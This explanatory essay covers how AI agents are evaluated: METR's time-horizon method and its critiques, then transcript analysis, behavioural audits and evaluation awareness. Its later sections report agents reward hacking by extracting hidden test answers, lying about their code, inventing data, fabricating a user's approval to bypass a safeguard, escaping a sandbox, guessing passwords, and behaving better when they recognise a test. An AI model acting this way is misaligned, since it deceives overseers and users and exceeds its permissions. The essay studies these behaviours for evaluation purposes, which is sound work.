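GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores don't show what either model can do. METR instead measures ability in human working time. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it should succeed with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should therefore succeed in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks.

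### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays people with experience in these fields to attempt the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. A program checks the results. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

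An agent then attempts every task several times. Six runs per task is standard, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists METR's current results. METR chooses the scaffold beforehand, using a separate, smaller set of tasks. Afterwards, people review runs that look like *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a passing grade in a way the task's writers didn't intend.

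The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time people need for the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. This is the logistic curve from item response theory. Epoch AI infers the difficulty of a test from models' scores, whereas METR uses the logarithm of $t$ as the difficulty. Going from one hour to two therefore makes a task harder by the same amount as going from ten hours to twenty.

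Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, or 480 minutes, and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is 480 / 2^2.31, or about 97 minutes. For 99%, ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.595, which is 7.66 doublings, so the 99% horizon is about 2.4 minutes. Someone who needs the agent to succeed 99% of the time could therefore give it only very short tasks, even though it succeeds at half of 8-hour tasks.

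METR also gives similar tasks less weight. It sorts tasks into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Under this rule, the 18 machining jobs in Agents' Last Exam would together count as about 4.2 tasks. To compute confidence intervals, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and runs at random and refits the curve each time.

### The horizon isn't a running time

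An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, though people often take it to mean that an agent can work for eight hours without supervision. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go. An agent could also run for a week on a simple job, such as checking a website every minute, without having a long horizon.

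METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task. A typical long task in its suite is closer to debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

METR times people who have about five years of relevant experience on average but have never seen the project before. It therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time. If a regular developer would finish a "two-hour" task in 30 minutes, an agent that completes it saves the company 30 minutes.

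### From one hour to the end of the suite

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The leading model in their paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. By late 2025, newer models could complete so many of the suite's tasks that METR needed harder ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the rest were estimates.

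METR also estimated the older models' horizons again.

| Model | 50% horizon, 2025 suite | 50% horizon, January 2026 suite | Confidence interval, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |

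With METR's new tasks, weak models' measured horizons fell and strong models' rose, although the models themselves hadn't changed. This made progress look faster, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR calls this 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time 20% shorter means about 26% more doublings per year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

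Within a few months, the larger suite had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models precisely. In March 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When an agent passes so many of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success curve crosses 50%. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. METR excludes models above that limit when it fits the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI and the software business, does the same in its projections.

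The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, as well as some that require judgement, on which models did worse. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that pace they grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original doubling time of seven months.

### A constant chance of failure

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but it gives no reason. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a model that does. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human time, so success decays as a radioactive substance does:

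$$p = 2^{-t/h}.$$

An agent with an 8-hour horizon then passes half of all 8-hour tasks, a quarter of 16-hour tasks and an eighth of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 480 × log₂(1/0.8) minutes, or about 155 minutes, and its 99% horizon is about 7 minutes.

In the model, a task is a chain of steps, and one bad step ruins the result. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, an agent gets through 100 steps 37% of the time, and its chance of success falls to 50% at 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.1%, it falls to 50% at 693 steps. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the horizon ten times as long, though the change looks small on a test of single steps. When METR announced the 2025 paper, it said that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for any one of them.

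Real agents can notice a mistake and fix it. If an agent repairs half its errors, the rate of fatal errors halves and its horizon doubles. Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments that gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, so that only the execution could go wrong. Models that didn't reason before answering made more errors per step once they had made some, while Qwen3 with reasoning switched on was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. Asking a model to reconsider its work doesn't always help, because it can also make correct answers wrong.

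The failure rate may also fall as tasks get longer. A Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last, allows for this with an extra number $k$:

$$p = 2^{-(t/h)^k}.$$

With $k=1$, this is Ord's model. With $k$ below 1, the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. The table shows the horizons under all three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours.

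| Success rate | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.4 min | 7 min | 0.4 min |
| 90% | 38 min | 73 min | 21 min |
| 80% | 97 min | 155 min | 73 min |
| 50% | 8 h | 8 h | 8 h |
| 20% | 40 h | 19 h | 33 h |

The curves give horizons within about a factor of two of each other at 80%, but at 99% the longest horizon is 17 times the shortest. Ord's model is the simplest, since it has only one number per agent. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which considers both approaches for maths problems, points out that METR's curve has an extra number for each model, so it doesn't have to follow exponential decay.

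### Tasks an agent always passes or never passes

METR examined GPT-5, whose estimated 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent were equally likely to fail every task of a given length, it would pass each task at its 50% horizon about half the time. Over six runs, it would get the same result every time on only about 3% of those tasks.

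A task's difficulty for GPT-5 therefore depends on a lot besides its length. A user who knows which tasks the model always passes could rely on it for tasks much longer than its 80% horizon.

This doesn't rule out a constant failure rate within each task. Suppose half of all tasks suit an agent and half don't. It passes 50% of the first kind at a length of 32 hours and 50% of the second kind at 2 hours, with a constant failure rate within each kind. Across all tasks, the agent passes 73% at 2 hours, 45% at 8 hours and 25% at 32 hours. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate and the agent passed 45% at 8 hours, it would pass only 4% at 32 hours. The mixture produces a much flatter curve, even though the agent's failure rate doesn't fall during any task.

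*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) examines this problem using METR's public records of about 64,000 runs. The records show how success at the end of a task depends on the task's length. Using them to infer how the risk of failure changes during a task requires assuming that the first two hours of an eight-hour task are like a two-hour task. That assumption failed in a controlled experiment, so data of this kind can't settle whether Ord's model is right about what happens during a run. Records of when each run went wrong would be better evidence.

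### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

Many users would care more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one. METR says it leaves out the 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, which would have to be very short and so would be harder to design and time, and because a few broken tasks or a different choice of curve could change the result a lot.

Broken tasks reduce an agent's 99% horizon by a much larger proportion than its 50% horizon. Suppose the agent with the 8-hour horizon fails an extra 0.5% of its runs, whatever their length, because of faulty graders or similar accidents. Its 50% horizon falls by about 1%, from 480 to 474 minutes, while its 99% horizon falls by more than half, from 2.4 minutes to 1.1. If accidents spoil more than 1% of runs, the agent has no 99% horizon.

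METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. But METR (2026) acknowledges that the two horizons aren't fully independent, since both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. Their similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can also get a lower 80% horizon, because the curve has to become flatter to fit the new successes. On the 2025 suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (289 minutes against 173) but a slightly shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes against 32).

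### How much depends on the curve and the tasks

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too flat. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then published a note on how much other choices matter.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
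| Only tasks that aren't public | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly downwards for recent models |
| Correction for errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models (0–60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0–50%) |

In one test in the note, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every run at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the record, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few careless failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

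A version with the same slope for every model best predicted results on unseen task families. If that version is right, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so reporting both adds no information.

METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction. Without the 34 public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. *how to game the metr plot* (shash42, 2025) made a similar complaint about the first suite, which had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range that determined most of the 2025 results. The topics of those tasks were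 public, so a developer could have trained for them, perhaps without meaning to. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other data, which a few gamed tasks can't explain.

The scaffold and token budget also affect the measured horizon. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes with METR's old testing software and 164 minutes with its new software, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. Larger token budgets raised horizons several-fold on AISI's cyber tasks.

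### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line between log time and difficulty with a spline, a flexible curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others. They also gave each task its own difficulty, since tasks of the same length can differ a lot.

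Difficulty barely rose as task length went from 2 to 30 minutes, but was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump. In cross-validation, which tested predictions on unseen task families, the new method scored better than METR's on all 12 measures.

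Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. The reanalysis doesn't dispute the exponential trend.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates an ability for each model, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does. After rescaling, those abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), more closely than the new horizons do. This helps explain why the trend is so smooth. METR's figure may be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of the length of task a model can do. Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with length on tasks of several days. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

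The repeated runs also confirm on a larger scale what METR found for GPT-5. If METR's probabilities were right and runs were independent, a model would get the same result in every run of a task about 60% of the time. The observed figure was 83%.

### How long people really take

All these curves depend on the human times, which contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Combining four attempts reduces this to a factor of about 1.6. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Those estimates are usually within a factor of four.

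Random errors in the recorded task times probably lead METR to overestimate the best models' horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times happen to be too high. When METR capped all times at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

Leaving out failed attempts, by contrast, can make the estimated human time too short. Suppose two people finish a task in one and two hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR's method uses only the first two times and records their geometric mean, 1.4 hours. Counting the third person's time as eight hours would raise the mean to 2.5 hours, and the true figure might be higher still. ErnestScribbler (29 November 2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times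 also made the horizons' confidence intervals 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

In every variation, though, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler says METR may introduce such an error by giving harder tasks to better people, which outsiders can't test. Suppose horizons rose from 1 hour to 16 hours in 16 months, a doubling every four months. If an average professional would need 32 hours for the "16-hour" tasks but still one hour for the short ones, the true doubling time would be 3.2 months.

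Every reanalysis so far has therefore still found a steady exponential rise, but the horizon of any particular recent model could easily be wrong by a factor of two. ErnestScribbler's 10% also understates the uncertainty in the doubling time, since changing the tasks moved it from 165 days to 131. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends that describe METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, whereas METR's own note suggests they may be too short. I would put little weight on any single 80% figure until someone has resolved that disagreement.

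People fail long tasks too, so a 50% success rate may be closer to human performance than it sounds. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task at which an agent is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Part of this difference comes from geometry. Suppose people succeed half the time at 32-hour tasks, with a slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, with a slope of 0.6. The agent is more reliable than people on tasks shorter than 30 minutes. If its 50% horizon doubles to 16 hours, the crossing point moves to 4 hours, eight times as far. When two curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either moves their crossing point a long way, so this measure is also much more sensitive to errors. The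 measure also depends heavily on why people failed. A contractor who gives up on an unfamiliar project after a few hours might have finished it as part of a regular job.

### Horizons in other kinds of work

An agent's horizon depends on the kind of work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons at any given date. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with an 8-hour horizon for software might therefore have a horizon of minutes for one job and weeks for another. Even within software, the agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks.

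The similar trends in different fields are also not fully independent evidence. A critic in Transformer, an AI news outlet, objects that many of the human completion times in other fields are guesses by people who labelled the tasks. The critic adds that developers train their models hard for all of these benchmarks, so the same errors could produce similar trends across fields.

In some fields, the method hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which the time people needed for a task barely predicted whether a model would succeed. Another study found only a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A program can still fit a curve to such data and calculate a horizon. But if an agent passes 55% of ten-minute tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% means very little, and a slight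 improvement in the agent would move it by hours. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that other fields, such as robotics, may need a different measure of difficulty.

Very long tasks raise another problem because they can be easier to divide among several people. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split, since each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and Cotra suspects that many large projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size, with some agents planning and others doing the parts. A horizon of 1,000 hours would then add little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by how many days or weeks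 a large team would need instead of how long one person would. By that measure, work that divides easily would count as short, even if it took one person a year.

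## What does the record of an agent's actions show that its score does not?

An agent's time horizon also depends on how testers count runs in which it cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR could make this comparison only because it had reviewed the transcripts, since a run that extracted the hidden answer can get the same score as one that solved the task.

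### From transcripts to a rate

*Transcript analysis* measures how often a behaviour occurs across many runs. A tester defines the behaviour, writes a rubric for recognising it, has a language model apply the rubric to every transcript, and checks some of the labels by hand.

A rubric has to be more specific than "the agent cheated". In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the tool-error rubric for AssistantBench, a test of web research, applies when an agent fails at the same navigation action at least twice in a row without changing its approach. Two readers would probably agree on whether that happened. Kapoor and colleagues revised their rubrics repeatedly, usually turning them into decision trees, and had GPT-5 apply them to 2,184 transcripts.

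The labelling model can flag a run that doesn't contain the behaviour, or miss one that does. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain the behaviour, and the model flags 90% of those but also 2% of the rest. It correctly flags 90 runs and wrongly flags 198, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong. With the same error rates, a much larger share of its flags would be correct if the behaviour were common.

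| Runs with the behaviour | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |

In the 1% case, counting flags would put the rate at 2.9%. The correction for a grader's errors also works for a labeller, and gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.1) = 1%. But a tester who thought the false-positive rate was 2.5% rather than 2% would get 0.4% from the same flags. Reading every flagged run is safer for rare behaviours.

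Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, the 9,712 runs without a flag include 10 that should have had one. If a tester reads 100 of the unflagged runs and finds no cases of the behaviour, up to about 3% of them (roughly 290 runs) could still contain it. The true rate across all runs could be from 0.9% to 3.8%.

Kapoor and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the cases the labeller had flagged under three rubrics. The labeller was right in 87% of 49 cases, 94% of 36 and all of 31. With only 31 cases, the true rate for the third rubric could still be 89%. The team didn't measure how many cases the labeller missed, because the transcripts were too long and complex. The 87% is for a rubric on agents breaking instructions, which the labeller found in two thirds of failed AssistantBench runs, so it is weak evidence of how well the labeller would find something rare, such as an agent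 copying a leaked answer.

People can also mistake a correct cheating flag for a grader error. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that a grader had marked as cheating and at first suspected a bug in the grader. On a closer look, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 had lied about which numbers its code used.

Testers can measure how often a labeller misses a behaviour by planting that behaviour in some runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which agents had to carry out a second task alongside their main one, while another model, the monitor, tried to spot it. METR knew which runs contained a second task, so it could tell when the monitor missed one. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong its model was relative to the agent's. A labeller's error rates measured on one agent may therefore not hold for a better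 one.

### Passes and failures that look alike

In some of the leaderboard's transcripts, agents passed tasks without doing the work. On CORE-Bench, one agent searched a study's code for an axis label instead of running the code, and another wrote invented values into the file after getting errors. On AssistantBench, agents came across the benchmark's answers online eight times, but in two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues describe, the agent didn't use the answer it had found.

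Successful runs can also be careless. The labeller found that the agent broke an instruction in 45% of the AssistantBench runs that counted as successes, compared with 67% of failures. One agent, for example, found the nearest bar and claimed it had wheelchair access without checking any source.

A score of zero can also hide costly mistakes, such as the wrong-card bookings in τ-bench. In one, the agent charged $2,010 for a customer with a $1,000 budget. Another agent refunded $200 where the rules allowed $100. Kapoor and colleagues list eight such harmful actions but do not report how often they occur. All eight come from the scaffold whose instructions contained some of the test's tasks. The team discovered this leak from its transcripts after spending about $1,000 on the runs.

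Many failed runs also contained a fault in the test or its software, such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with such a fault | Successful runs with such a fault |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

These faults didn't necessarily cause the failures. On AssistantBench, the rubric covers only runs in which the agent never gave a final answer, so almost every run it flags will be a failure. To find out whether a fault mattered, a tester would have to restore the environment to the moment before it, fix it and let the agent continue. Kapoor and colleagues didn't have the resources to do this.

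Other faults are easy to miss. If an agent hits a provider's usage limit and the scaffold doesn't report the error, the run looks like an ordinary wrong answer. Instructions can also conflict. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents that can't find the information should return an empty reply, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they couldn't answer, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer.

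METR often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. Its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but a full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks.

### How to score a run that cheated

By June 2025, METR was seeing increasingly clear examples of reward hacking on its tasks. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. On some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another task, it extracted source code that stated the expected answer.

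METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs. Its reviewers then have to decide how to score them. Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times and succeeds honestly in three runs, fails honestly in three, and passes by cheating in four.

| Treatment of the four runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3/10 = 30% |
| Count as successes | 7/10 = 70% |
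| Leave out | 3/6 = 50% |

METR normally counts runs in which the agent cheated as failures. This is the right choice for a user who wants to know how often the agent did the task as asked. But it can understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving these runs out assumes that honest attempts would have gone as well as the other six, which overstates the agent's ability if agents mostly cheat when they are stuck.

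For Sol, leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The estimated horizon was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR doesn't consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. It also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a cheating rate, like a success rate, depends on more than the model.

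The measured rate of cheating also depends on whether testers count all attempts or only those that worked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's report on its tests of the model, gives both rates for training. Depending on the model, roughly 20% to 28% of episodes included an attempt to get answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials. On a large group of coding tasks, cheating earned a reward in only about 0.06% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. A low rate of successful cheating could result from either a more honest model or better-protected graders.

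A stronger model can find loopholes that weaker models miss. Anthropic had used older models to test its computer-use training environments for loopholes. When it checked the environments again, about half rewarded some form of hacking or had a loophole that allowed it. Benchmarks probably have the same problem, so testers should check them again with each new generation of models.

### What an agent tends to do

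One success in several attempts may be enough to show that an agent can do something, but measuring how often it tends to do it requires a rate, which depends on the situations in the test. On a fixed set of older training environments, for example, Anthropic's classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing passwords and other credentials or looking for ones it shouldn't have. Across all of the model's training environments, the rate was 0.43%. In a separate test, where a login screen blocked the task and the model hadn't been given a password, it tried to guess one in every run. The first two figures count only clear-cut cases, which explains part of the gap. Some training environments had also rewarded guessing.

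An *automated behavioural audit* is designed to test an agent in many situations. It mostly creates situations that invite rule violations, whereas the compliance measure in the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues counts violations during ordinary tasks. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions per model, using about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model plays the user and can invent tools and their results, or connect the agent to a real computer in a sandbox. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A third model then scores the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

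The judge scores every transcript for every kind of behaviour, so even a conversation about personal finances gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of its models. Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user. At a rate of 0.01%, a million responses a day would include 100 such cases.

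If each audit session had a 1 in 10,000 chance of showing such behaviour, 4,100 sessions would have only a 34% chance of showing it at least once. Anthropic raises that chance by basing some scenarios on real sessions in which a model acted destructively or recklessly.

Anthropic says its audit has limited coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. External testers caught some recent incidents that its own evaluations had missed. In one of thousands of trials at a partner organisation, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in the sandbox to read files outside it. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Testers who keep transcripts can run such searches when they learn of a new problem.

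A model used as the judge may also be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

### When the agent recognises the test

An audit is informative only if the agent behaves as it would elsewhere. METR says that AI systems typically recognize when they are being tested and that they then choose to behave better. A model's suspicion that it is being tested, called *evaluation awareness*, may appear in its reasoning or may be detectable only in its internal activity.

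cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measurement of both from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript. A judge then decides whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

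cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how far, or in which direction, this changes behaviour. A model that suspects a test might be more careful, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of sessions. If the model behaved perfectly in the 43% where it recognised a test, and normally in the rest, its rate outside tests would be 2% / 0.57 = 3.5%. The rate could be much higher if the scenarios it recognised were the ones most likely to tempt it.

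peralice measured the effect of telling a model that it was being tested. The test environment offered a tempting shortcut, and in half of the comparison its instructions began with a sentence saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took it with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

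The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Being told about a test may also affect a model differently from figuring out that it is being tested. If Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the runs where it wasn't told, the comparison understates the effect.

In most of peralice's other environments with planted shortcuts, Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated. But it did exploit weaknesses in an ordinary programming task from Terminal-Bench, so it may simply have become better at recognising planted shortcuts. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This could likewise mean that the models are more honest or that they are better at spotting tests.

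Evidence from earlier in 2026 was less worrying. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but with only modest effects on its behaviour. Together with the small change for Fable 5.1, this suggests that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and that the second may be recent.

The record can also show that a model reasoned about a grader. In Anthropic's training data, Mythos 5.1 did so in most of the long coding tasks at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the instructions hadn't mentioned a grader. In alignment-related training tasks, the rate was about 5% by the end. Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involved gaming the grader.

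METR is considering several remedies. Testers could build highly realistic simulations, though METR isn't sure this is feasible. They could also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning or internal activity, or investigate incidents from real use. Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial scenarios, but testers can't repeat them under controlled conditions or choose which situations arise.

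### Why the agent did it

A transcript contains only what a model wrote and did, which may not reveal what drove its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 can control the content of its written reasoning more reliably than almost any earlier Claude model. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model's reasoning may become harder to monitor.

A change in what models write can therefore be hard to interpret. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without mentioning it.

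METR finds it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. On this view, neither a high nor a low count of incidents is good news by itself, and it matters how the developer reduced it. OpenAI avoids training models against their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to hide their intentions. Outsiders need access to a company's internal systems to check whether a model has improved or only become better at evading its monitors.

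Many questions about an agent's actions don't depend on its motives. If an agent charged the wrong card, the record shows that, whatever the agent was thinking. Written reasoning has also been useful despite its limits. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

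Testers can also change a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changes, as peralice did by adding one sentence. This doesn't require trusting the model's own account. Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal representations of being tested. If a model misbehaves more when these are suppressed, its good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test. But suppressing them may also disturb other parts of the model's thinking, so testers need to compare the result with the effect of an equally strong change to something unrelated.

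## How can work without a checkable answer be measured?

A reviewer can tell from a transcript that an agent charged the wrong card, but not whether a research plan it wrote was worth pursuing. Experts may disagree about the plan, and finding out could take months of work. Some ideas look poor at first, and their value becomes clear only years later.

Most tests leave out work without a checkable answer. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's time-horizon tasks, like most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A program can check that a bug is gone, but not whether the bug was worth fixing, whether a design will suit its users or whether an argument about ethics is good.

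Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to train on as well as to test, so agents may be weakest at the work that tests leave out. To measure that work, testers have to use somebody's judgment instead of a stored answer, and the result can only be as reliable as that judgment.

### Rating arguments with a rubric

A rubric divides quality into narrower questions and defines what each score means. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) uses one to build LMCA, a test of how well models judge arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Experts who disagree about whether utilitarianism is right may still agree on whether a particular objection to it works.

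Each item in LMCA pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of it. An expert scores the critique from 0 to 1 on several points. The most important are centrality (how much the position depends on what the critique attacks), strength (how far the attack succeeds) and correctness. The expert also gives an overall score.

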